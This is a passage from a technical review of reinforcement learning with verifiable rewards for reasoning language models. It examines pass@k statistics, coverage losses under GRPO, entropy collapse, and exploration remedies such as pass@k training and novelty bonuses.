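Some papers draw stronger conclusions than these scores support. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses eight attempts and describes pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere in the model's output distribution. But a model that solves a problem 31% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all eight attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a k between 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances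 to reach the correct answer. A small k limits lucky guesses but is also likely to miss rare solutions. Researchers can avoid this trade-off by using a large k on problems whose answers are hard to guess.

Even 1,024 attempts can be too few to show which problems a model can solve. On the dice puzzles in Reasoning Gym, ProRL's starting model solved none within four attempts, 48% within 1,024 and all of them within 8,192. A researcher who stopped at 1,024 would have classed more than half of the puzzles as beyond the model.

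The bound applies to a problem chosen in advance and is misleading for problems chosen because the model failed them. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 0.2% of the time. After 1,024 attempts at each, about 13 problems will have no success. If the researcher makes another 1,024 attempts at each of those 13 with the same model, about 11 will be solved at least once. If the model had undergone RL between the two batches, the researcher could credit RL with these solutions even if it had changed nothing.

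Pooling failures over several problems gives a tighter bound, but only on the model's average success rate across them. The grammar model's bound of about 0.01% covers its average over 32 problems. It holds even if the problems differ in difficulty, as long as the attempts are independent and the researchers fixed the set beforehand. It doesn't hold for each problem, because the model could be unable to solve 31 of them and still solve the other 0.29% of the time. Applying the pooled bound to every problem assumes that they are equally hard, and applying it to new problems of the same kind assumes that the tested ones are a fair sample.

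Pooling attempts across puzzles can tighten the bound on a model's average success rate. In DELTA, the starting model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 HAS test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%, about a hundredth of the bound from a single puzzle. One program generated all the puzzles, so it is reasonable to treat them as about equally difficult, though some sequences are probably harder to detect than others.

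### Settings that move the crossing point

The number of attempts at which two curves cross depends partly on how researchers run the test.

Yue and colleagues found that the base model did worse at sampling temperatures above 1.0, as its text became less coherent, while the RL-trained model stayed fairly stable. They used 0.6 because both models did well there. A comparison at 1.2 would have favoured the trained model and probably raised the k at which the base model overtakes it.

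Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of the prompt to avoid teaching the base model through it. But giving both models the same prompt still favours the one trained with it for hundreds of steps. The base model often produced badly formatted or meaningless text, and worked examples would probably have helped it catch up with fewer samples. The format mismatches that Wu and colleagues corrected in Reasoning Gym also put the starting model at a disadvantage. When asked to factorise 561, for example, it might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17", while the verifier accepted only "3 × 11 × 17".

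**Answer length.** On AIME 2024, ProRL's starting model averaged 16,363 tokens per answer and ProRL averaged 7,786, under a limit of 32,768. Yue and colleagues' limit of 16,384 would have cut off many of the starting model's answers. Length also affects how many attempts a model can make within a given token budget. ProRL can make about two attempts with the tokens its starting model uses for one, whereas DAPO-32B's base model can make more than five attempts at an AIME problem with the tokens the trained model uses for one.

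**Benchmark difficulty.** Benchmarks that the starting model nearly solves leave little room for gains. Near the maximum score, one or two problems can decide which curve is higher, and the verifier may make mistakes on those problems. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, a model that never solves a problem still has a 56% chance of getting credit for it within 8,192 attempts.

### Gains and losses that cancel

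Two models can have the same pass@k but solve different problems. On a LiveBench task about correcting typing errors, Wu and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B and the model it was trained from with RL each solved 12 of 50 questions, but only 10 of those questions were the same. Supervised fine-tuning can also change which problems a model solves without changing its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 19 of 30 AIME 2024 problems both before and after fine-tuning, but four of the 19 were different.

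An unchanged score can't show that the model still solves the same problems after training, because gains and losses can cancel out. A list of gained and lost problems can overstate the effect of training, because some of the changes are due to chance. Researchers can measure how many by comparing two separate batches of samples from the starting model. If those batches differ on four problems, then four differences after RL are no evidence that training changed which problems the model can solve.

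### A solution found once in 10,000 samples

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it hardly "has" the solution for someone without a verifier. Nothing distinguishes the correct answer from the 9,999 wrong ones, and a majority vote would almost certainly miss it. With a verifier, the same person could find the solution by drawing enough samples.

Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring reliability explicitly. Their score, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

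pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

At k = 1,024, 95% of the weight falls on success rates τ below 0.29%, so the score reflects almost nothing about reliable success. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of OMEGA problem that differed from the training problems. Before GRPO, the model solved 14.9% of the test problems in at least a fifth of attempts and 1.1% in at least four fifths. After GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

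Cover@τ is a better guide to what a user gets, but it can't distinguish discovery from redistribution on its own. Raising a problem's success rate from 1% to 50% improves Cover@τ at a threshold of 20%, and RL does exactly this under the redistribution view. Detecting discovery requires measuring both a very low success rate before training and a high one after it.

*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on the solutions that RL can reach, since training reinforces only what the model samples. But the grammar experiment shows that a score at a fixed k can't be a strict bound.

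How much a rare success means also depends on how often guessing would produce it. Random guessing on AIME is right once in 1,000 attempts, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 is doing worse than chance. For a long program that must pass demanding tests, success by chance is practically impossible, so one success in 10,000 shows that the model can produce a whole solution. Whether a model "has" a solution is therefore less informative than its success rate, the rate expected from guessing, and the number of samples someone could practically draw.

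### A test for both sides

The following protocol would give each view a fair chance of being wrong.

1. **Choose the problems first.** Use at least 100 new problems whose answers are hard to guess, such as programs with thorough tests or proofs that a machine can check. Include kinds of problem that the starting model rarely solves.
2. **Give each model its best conditions.** On separate practice problems, choose the prompt, worked examples, temperature and length limit that suit each model at the planned number of attempts. Accept correct answers in any readable format.
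3. **Find the starting model's failures, then check them.** Draw 1,024 answers per problem from the model that RL started from. For every problem with no success, draw 8,192 new ones. Keep only the problems that it fails again, and use only the second batch to calculate the bound.
4. **Test the trained model for reliability.** Count a problem as discovered if the trained model solves at least 20 of 100 new attempts. Its observed success rate is then more than 500 times the starting model's upper bound of 0.037%.
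5. **Check the reasoning blind.** Where the verifier can't check the whole solution, have people read successful answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. Apply the same standard to short and long answers, and remove successes that rest on faulty reasoning.
6. **Count losses by the same rule.** Swap the models and repeat steps 3 to 5 to find problems that the starting model solves reliably and the trained model no longer solves.
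7. **Publish the list of problems and the token cost.** Report gains and losses separately. Also compare two batches from the starting model, to show how many differences arise by chance.

With 100 problems and answers of 5,000 tokens, the second batch in step 3 would take at most about 4 billion tokens, which is feasible for a small model. If several problems pass steps 3 to 5, supporters of the redistribution view could still argue that the solutions combine familiar steps, but not that the starting model would have found them with a few thousand more samples. If hardly any problems pass after long training on varied tasks, supporters of the discovery view would have to accept that the training mainly made existing solutions more reliable.

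## Why RL loses some solutions while gaining others

Coverage falls when a model loses more problems than it gains, so it can still gain some when coverage falls. Showing that RL taught the model nothing new therefore requires a separate count of gains, though supporters of the redistribution view often cite the falling total as evidence.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports how many problems a model gained and lost in an ordinary RLVR run. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes, through about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch. It tested the model on 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Before training, the model solved 711 of these within 256 samples and failed the other 265. After two epochs, it solved 70 of those 265. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them and no longer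 solved 152 of the 711.

The table sorts these problems by how many of the 256 samples were correct. The samples come from the trained model for gained problems and from the starting model for lost problems.

| Correct samples | Gained after 2 epochs | Gained after 20 epochs | Lost after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

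Chance explains some of the gains, since a second batch from the starting model would also have solved some of the 265 problems. But if a problem's success rate has not changed and five samples across the two batches are correct, there is only a 3% chance that all five are in the later batch, and the same chance that all five are in the earlier one. Three gained problems and 32 lost ones have at least five correct samples in one batch and none in the other, so the evidence for losses is much stronger.

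After 20 epochs, only one of the 38 gained problems had at least ten correct samples, a success rate of about 4% or higher. The run shows that coverage can fall while a model gains some problems, but these gains are too unreliable to count as discovery.

### How one correct method crowds out another

The ideal KL-regularised update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same amount, so it can't favour one correct method over another. Policy gradient can. Suppose that each possible answer to a prompt has its own score z in a softmax. A small step of size η changes the scores by, on average,

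Δz(y) = η · π(y) · (r(y) − p),

where p is the success rate. The factor π(y) appears because the model learns only from answers it samples. If one correct answer is ten times as common as another, its score rises ten times as fast.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 3% of the time, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. By the time repeated small steps have raised the success rate to 99%, algebra accounts for about 98% of answers and geometry for 0.8%. The ideal update would have left geometry at 9%. Geometry ends up less common than at the start, even though the verifier gave every geometry solution full reward. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in RLVR, where common correct solutions collect most of the reward because the model samples them most often.

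The model now solves this problem almost every time. But if training has made it less likely to try geometry in general, it will less often solve other problems that only geometry can solve.

### Rare solutions that training seldom samples

Training on those other problems could preserve geometry by rewarding it, but only if the model samples a correct geometry solution to them. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that coverage falls mainly because this seldom happens. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains no success 92% of the time, so on average the first success comes on the thirteenth visit to the problem. GRPO makes no update from groups without a success. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared parameters, and the rare solution may disappear before training has rewarded it.

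Zhou tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B three times, with different random seeds, on olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. The losses should fall on what Zhou calls boundary problems, which the starting model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts, so its success rate on them is between about 0.2% and 10%. In a diagnostic set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems, and coverage of the boundary group fell by 39 points.

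Zhou then added a safeguard, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, which samples the starting model eight times on each training problem. If at least one answer is correct, training uses ordinary GRPO. If none is correct, a KL penalty replaces the GRPO update and keeps the model close to the starting model on that problem. The safeguard protected about 70% of the training problems and cut the number of lost boundary problems to 91.

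| Omni-MATH test problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with safeguard | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Protecting most of the hard problems thus improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage. Zhou stresses that the safeguard preserves solutions and does not discover new ones. Problems that the starting model almost never solved produced hardly any correct answers with or without the safeguard. A penalty for diverging from the starting model can't add solutions, so the rise in coverage from 69.1% to 73.0% probably comes from the ordinary GRPO updates on the other 30% of training problems.

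Zhou's tables give 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems of all kinds, which can't both be counts from the same set. The safeguard reduces both, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The theory behind it also assumes, without deriving this from GRPO, that training pushes each problem's success rate to either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the rate starts above some threshold.

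### Falling entropy

Many researchers attribute both the loss of coverage and the levelling-off of accuracy to falling entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. When nothing in training held entropy up, accuracy R followed the average entropy per token H along the curve

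R = −a · exp(H) + b,

with a and b fitted to each model and dataset. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve.

At zero entropy, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of b − a. Cui and colleagues say this conditionally supports the claim that RL can't exceed the base model's limits, but they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to RL itself. The ceiling is on single-attempt accuracy and doesn't directly limit coverage, but a model with no entropy gives the same answer every time, so its pass@k equals its pass@1 for every k. Ordinary runs can stop well short of zero entropy. At the end of Yue and colleagues' controlled run, pass@256 on the test problems was still more than twice pass@1.

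Entropy falls because RL mostly rewards choices that the model already favours. For small changes Δz in the token scores, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π, Δz ),

where the covariance is positive if the scores of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Raising the likely token to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the unlikely one to 20% increases it to 0.50. Rewarding a rare correct step therefore increases variety, but such steps make up few of the samples. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

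Accuracy can still improve without a fall in entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of a run without the bonus. This doesn't refute the curve, which applies only to training without such measures.

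Entropy is also an imperfect guide to coverage. Across the checkpoints Jin and colleagues examined, the correlation between entropy and pass@64 ranged from 0.13 to 0.59 on five mathematics benchmarks and was slightly negative on programming and instruction following. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several RL algorithms and finds that ranking them by final pass@64 gives a different order from ranking them by entropy. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model it trained solved 71.0% of MATH500 with greedy decoding.

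Token entropy can rise while final answers become less varied, as it did in ProRL, partly because it measures variety in wording as well as in method. A model can phrase one method in many ways or write several methods in predictable language, but coverage of hard problems depends on the number of methods.

### Learning only from failures

The overtraining study blames the loss of coverage on updates that can no longer increase it. The effect of a small rise in a problem's success rate on its pass@k is

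d(pass@k)/dp = k(1 − p)^(k−1).

At k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to a problem's success rate is 256 when that rate is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when it is one in eight. If a problem with one correct rollout in a group of eight has a true success rate of one in eight, it therefore has almost nothing left to gain in pass@256. Training on it can still make the model more reliable, but it also narrows the model's choices on other problems. During training, the share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

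To test this explanation, the study trained separate models, each only on problems with a given number of correct rollouts out of eight: zero, one, four or eight. Training on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on the harder benchmarks. Training on the easier groups lowered it, and the decline grew with the number of correct rollouts.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, so the group with no correct rollouts would have produced no update. The study did not subtract the average. It gave each correct rollout a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, so when all eight rollouts failed, training made all eight answers less likely and moved the lost probability to other answers.

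A model can gain coverage in this way without ever sampling a correct answer. Suppose it gives one wrong answer 20% of the time and a correct one 0.2% of the time. If training halves the probability of the wrong answer and redistributes the freed probability among the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, the correct answer rises to 0.225%, and pass@256 rises from 40% to 44%. The gain comes from spreading probability more widely, which can improve the success rate over many attempts while barely changing it for a single attempt.

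The zero-success group also contained many problems that the model could already solve. If the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, all eight rollouts fail 87% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training problems affects coverage, but a higher pass@256 doesn't show that the model learned solutions it couldn't reach before. Each result comes from a single run with one 7-billion-parameter model.

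Repeated rewards for problems that the model always solves can't be the only cause of the losses. GRPO ignores groups in which every rollout is correct, yet its pass@256 in the same study still fell by 3.2 points on MATH500 and by 6.6 on AIME 2025.

### Primacy bias and near-linear training

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) traces both the loss of solutions and the scarcity of new ones to pretraining. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first, even when later data call for something different.

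They first studied a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits, because they could control all of its data. In pretraining, the frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to i^(−β), so at their main setting of β = 1.2 the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for the right digit.

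RL on mostly common digits, or on all digits equally, reduced coverage. RL on mostly rare digits improved it at first, but performance on the common digits steadily worsened and coverage eventually fell. A network that began RL with random parameters showed no such decline. More uneven pretraining delayed progress on the rare digits.

The comparison with language models is loose. The task has only ten possible answers, so a network that picks digits at random has a 99% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 44 attempts. Coverage here mostly measures whether the network still gives the right digit some probability. The task also has no intermediate steps, so it can't show whether RL can build a new method from existing parts.

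Nguyen and colleagues then asked how far RL moves a real language model. If training changes the parameters only slightly, a linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀ should predict the trained model's token scores:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradients ∇f(θ₀) act as fixed features, and training only adjusts how they are combined. Researchers call this lazy training. The KL divergence between the trained model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four published RL models, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

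This result makes the theorems of Foster and colleagues and of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu more relevant to practice, since they also assume fixed features. But RL may still change behaviour substantially, because the formula compares next-token probabilities, and small differences can add up over thousands of tokens. The fine-tuned models had also learned long solutions from other models, whereas three of the four RL runs began with models that already reasoned at length. Some of the contrast may therefore come from how much each model had to change rather than from the training method. A larger departure from the approximation would be most likely in known cases of discovery, such as the DELTA experiments, and none of the four RL runs was such a case.

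### Harder problems and what the model forgets

Nguyen and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH problems of different difficulty. They ranked the problems by how often an RL-trained version of the model solved them and removed those it never solved, so even the hard group contained only problems that version had solved at least once. They later used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to compare training on only the hard problems with training on all of them. The table gives pass@128, measured after 512 training steps for the Qwen model.

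| Model and training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before RL | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen, all problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Llama, before RL | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama, all problems | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, hard only | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

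Hard-only training mostly avoided losses but added little. Its largest gain over the starting model, on OlympiadBench, was 1.1 points, or about seven problems. The Llama model trained this way scored below the starting model on two of the three benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so the small gains could be due to chance.

They then extended hard-only training of the Qwen model from 512 to 2,048 steps. Overall pass@128 declined, and the model became less accurate on easy problems. But pass@128 rose steadily on problems the starting model had never solved, which did not happen when training used all the problems. Selecting problems the model had failed earlier would produce some apparent gains by chance, but not a steady rise under only one kind of training. This is the study's best evidence that gains on previously unsolved problems can continue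 while overall pass@128 falls.

### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

Nguyen and colleagues use these results to reconcile the two views. In mathematics, the starting model already solves most problems given enough attempts, so it has many solutions to lose, and the losses hide the gains. The gains are visible on unfamiliar tasks because the model starts with few solutions there.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this explanation. Let C be the starting model's coverage, g the share of unsolved problems that RL gains, and l the share of solved problems that it loses. Then

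change in coverage = g(1 − C) − l · C.

In the 20-epoch run of the overtraining study, the starting model solved 73% of the problems. Training gained 14% of the problems it hadn't solved and lost 21% of those it had, so coverage fell by about 12 points. At the same rates, coverage would have risen by about 7 points on a benchmark where the starting model solved only 20% of the problems, and would have stayed the same where it solved about 40%. The same training could therefore look like discovery on one benchmark and redistribution on another, without any difference in how the model learns. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that coverage rises most where it starts low.

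The reconciliation is less consistent with the problems that ordinary RL loses. Of the 152 problems lost in that run, 120 were hard for the starting model, which had solved them in fewer than five of 256 samples. Forgetting easy problems can explain the decline in a long run on hard problems alone, but in ordinary training the model keeps practising easy problems and usually gets better at them. Training on easy problems alone also reduced coverage. Zhou's account, in which rare solutions disappear because training seldom samples them, fits these losses better.

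RL doesn't always produce gains on unfamiliar tasks, either. On the leg-counting puzzles in Reasoning Gym, RL lowered coverage even though ProRL's starting model had solved fewer than half of them. On the HAS puzzles, the starting model had no successes to lose, but it learned nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. Gains are easier to see when a model has little to forget, but it still needs a reward it can learn from.

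Gains do not always require long training. Cheng and colleagues widened coverage on Boxnet with only 200 steps of RL on mathematics. They attribute this to a change in how often the model picks each strategy, which requires no new features. Nguyen and colleagues, however, suggest that prolonged training lets a model move beyond its original features and adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

The studies also differ on whether training on hard problems helps preserve coverage. In a single control run, Zhou removed every problem that the safeguard would have protected, meaning those the starting model had failed eight times. Coverage was better than with ordinary GRPO, with a pass@256 of 70.5% compared with 68.4%. One possible reason is that GRPO gives a lone success in a group of eight a large advantage, even if the model reached the answer by luck. In the overtraining study, the model was trained on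 hard problems only when every rollout had failed, so lucky answers were never rewarded. But Nguyen and colleagues rewarded successes on hard problems and still found that training on them preserved coverage better than training on all problems. Their hard problems were ones that an RL-trained model could sometimes solve, whereas Zhou's included many that the model may have been unable to solve.

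## Whether better exploration removes the limit

Zhou's safeguard prevented most of the losses by changing the training recipe, so ordinary GRPO seems to narrow a model more than on-policy learning requires. Finding new solutions is harder than preventing these losses. If the model never samples a correct answer, training has to change either what it samples or what information the reward provides. The proposed remedies differ in how much outside information they add.

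| Remedy | Who writes the rollouts | Where new information enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a group for any success | The model | None; the verifier's results get new weights |
| Bonus for rare or novel answers | The model | Records of the model's own answers |
| Larger groups | The model | More verifier results per problem |
| Composed problems | The model | A rearranged problem set |
| Part of a solution in the prompt | The model, after reading the hint | A person's solution |
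| Another model's answers in the group | The model and a teacher | The teacher |
| Rewards for intermediate steps | The model | A judge of partial solutions |

### Rewarding a group for any success

Ordinary GRPO rewards each correct rollout separately, while pass@k training rewards a set of k rollouts if at least one is correct. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes how to do pass@k training either by deriving the gradient of pass@k directly or by adjusting GRPO's advantages. It relates both methods to surrogate rewards that training maximises in place of plain accuracy.

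Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, adjust the advantages. They sample N rollouts, consider every possible set of k, and give a set a reward of 1 if it contains a correct answer. If w of the N rollouts are wrong, the average reward over the sets is

R = 1 − C(w, k) / C(N, k),

with standard deviation σ = √(R(1 − R)). Each rollout then gets the average advantage of the sets it belongs to:

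A(correct) = (1 − R) / σ

A(wrong) = (1 − R − f) / σ, where f = C(w − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1).

Here f is the share of a wrong rollout's sets that contain no correct answer. For groups of eight and k = 4, the formulas give these advantages.

| Correct rollouts | Ordinary GRPO: correct / wrong | Pass@4 training: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no update | no update |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
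| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | no update |

Pass@4 training makes no update on a problem once five of the eight rollouts are correct, because every set of four then contains a success. It therefore avoids the updates that, according to the overtraining study, reduce coverage. The only correct rollout in a group gets about eight times the advantage of a correct rollout in a half-correct group, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO, so training concentrates on harder problems, though a group with no correct rollouts still produces no update.

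Chen, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles.

| Training | 7 billion parameters: pass@1 / pass@k | 32 billion parameters: pass@1 / pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

The advantage is large for the small model and nearly disappears for the large one. Much of the small model's final gain comes from cryptography puzzles, where its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. Ordinary training alone brought the large model to 95.8% on the same puzzles, so pass@k training may have helped the small model past an obstacle that a bigger model doesn't face. Training in two stages may also have helped because it lasted longer. The study compared values of k only from 4 to 16, so the results are weak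 evidence about coverage at hundreds of attempts.

A wrong answer shares the reward of any successful set it belongs to, so Chen, Qin and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from rewarding some wrong answers. Randomly flipping the rewards of 10% to 50% of wrong answers made the model worse, and flipping more of them made it worse still.

Pass@k training can lower single-attempt accuracy. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to how the objective reweights prompts. The pass@k gradient multiplies each prompt's ordinary gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the derivative of pass@k from the overtraining argument. At k = 8, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets a weight of 3.8, and one with an 80% success rate gets 0.0001. An update that raises the success rate on the hard prompt by one point and lowers it on the easy one by five improves average pass@8, even though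 average accuracy falls by two points. The 32-billion-parameter model's small loss in pass@1 fits this explanation but is too small to prove it.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) tested pass@k training on problems the model could not already solve, which matter most to the dispute over discovery. It used mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. On these problems, pass@k training had lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO and solved a smaller share of them, and larger values of k did more harm. The likely reason, shown in the table of advantages, is that pass@k training rewards a rare success less strongly. When one rollout in eight succeeds, the gap between its advantage and that of a failed rollout is 3.02 under GRPO but only 1.14 under pass@4 training.

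A version of the objective for graded rewards might avoid the problem. It gives a set its best score instead of 1 or 0, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits it to Walder and Karkhanis. If the score were the share of tests passed, a set could earn a nonzero reward before any program was fully correct. The new information would then come from partial credit, as it did in the HAS experiment.

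### Bonuses for rare and novel answers

An exploration bonus adds to the reward when the model produces something unusual. Unlike pass@k training, it can change the model even when every rollout fails.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, show why better exploration might be necessary. They counted how many training questions a model solved at least once during an RL run, and compared this with the same number of samples from the starting model. The RL run solved questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer. This would be very unlikely if training on one question did not affect the others, because the model would keep sampling answers to its unsolved questions as before. Instead, training on the solved questions made the model's answers to the unsolved ones less varied.

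Their bonuses depend only on the final answer. On average, a model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers to a question, so a program can easily count them. If the model has given answer a to question x a total of N(x, a) times, the basic bonus is

b(x, a) = min(1, 1/√N(x, a)).

This helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve its test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus rewarded the model too much for returning to wrong answers. They improved the method by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer that has appeared once gets +0.5 and one that has appeared 16 times gets −0.25.

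A second method penalises repetition only within the current group. Each rollout's reward falls by 1/n for every other rollout with the same answer, where n is the group size. If five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20, the penalties per rollout are 0.5, 0.125 and zero. On unsolved questions, a model trained this way gave an average of 5.4 different answers per group of eight, compared with 4.8 under GRPO.

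Averaged over three random seeds, both methods generally beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. However, the tests stopped at 32 attempts and compared the bonuses mainly with GRPO rather than with the starting model. A bonus for different final answers could also raise pass@k by encouraging guesses. Song and colleagues partly guard against this by excluding the answer's tokens from the update, so the bonus acts only on the reasoning before the answer. The method doesn't suit programs or proofs, which have too many possible forms to count.

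Song and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that even when a problem has few possible answers, learning can get harder as the number of reasoning paths grows. The difficulty depends only on the number of answers if learning about one path carries over to others that end in the same answer.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty inside the network instead, so their bonus also works where answers are hard to count. They average the last-layer activations over all the tokens of a rollout and compress the result into a vector h of 512 numbers. The reward for rollout i becomes

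rᵢ + β · hᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ hᵢ, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ.

The sum runs over the rollouts in the group, λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the size of the bonus. A rollout gets a smaller bonus when its vector points in a direction that many others share. For example, suppose λ is 1 and all the vectors have length 1. If seven rollouts share one direction and the eighth is perpendicular to it, each of the seven gets a bonus of β/8 and the eighth gets β/2.

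If all eight of those rollouts are wrong and GRPO normalises their rewards in the usual way, the unusual one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. The bonus therefore provides a training signal where GRPO alone would provide none, but the unusual failure it rewards may be a promising new approach or just strange text.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus and tested it with up to 256 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the GRPO model needed 256 attempts to solve as many problems as this model solved in 80, or 3.2 times as many. Across the three mathematics benchmarks, the ratio ranged from 3.2 to 13.4. The model trained with the bonus also did not show the usual fall below the starting model at large k. This is strong evidence that on-policy training does not inevitably cause the fall.

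The result from Tuyls and colleagues is weaker evidence of discovery. They describe the trained model's pass@k as competitive with the starting model's at every k, and 256 attempts can turn up many rare solutions. They also report that the trained model's answers were much more novel as measured by the starting model, but an answer can be unlikely because of its wording. In the worst case, the lower bound on sampling that Foster and colleagues proved still applies.

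A cruder bonus rewards entropy at every token. When Qu and colleagues added this bonus and a KL penalty to training on their hard problems, entropy rose out of control and the model solved about as few problems as before. Loosening the clipping limit on rare successful answers had much the same effect. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that a strong entropy bonus could make training collapse and that weaker ones never matched pass@k training. Making tokens more random is therefore a poor substitute for trying different approaches to a problem.

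### Larger groups and composed problems

Drawing more rollouts per problem is the most direct remedy. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success 1.6% of the time, and a group of 512 does so 40% of the time. Larger groups still can't reach extremely rare solutions.

Many training problems fall into the range where this matters. Qu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct correctly answered fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a common training set, within 32 attempts. BroRL restarted a stalled run with groups of 512 rollouts, but the gains were small and were in single-attempt accuracy. When Yue and colleagues increased the rollouts from eight to 32, the base model still overtook the trained one. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that adding rollouts kept improving pass@k when combined with pass@k training, so larger groups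 may work better with an objective that rewards variety.

*Composition-RL* deals with the opposite problem, training prompts that have become too easy. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 12,000 MATH problems, the share it solved in every rollout rose to about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 useful problems. After 250 steps, it failed every rollout on only about 5% of the problems.

The method has a language model join two problems. In the paper's example, the answer to an equation is 7, and a second problem contains the number 1. The joined problem calls the equation's answer X, replaces the 1 with Y and adds that Y is 6 less than X. A model then has to solve the equation to find Y before it can solve the second problem. If it solves each part 90% of the time and both 81% of the time, the chance that all eight rollouts succeed falls from 43% for either part alone to 19% for the joined problem.

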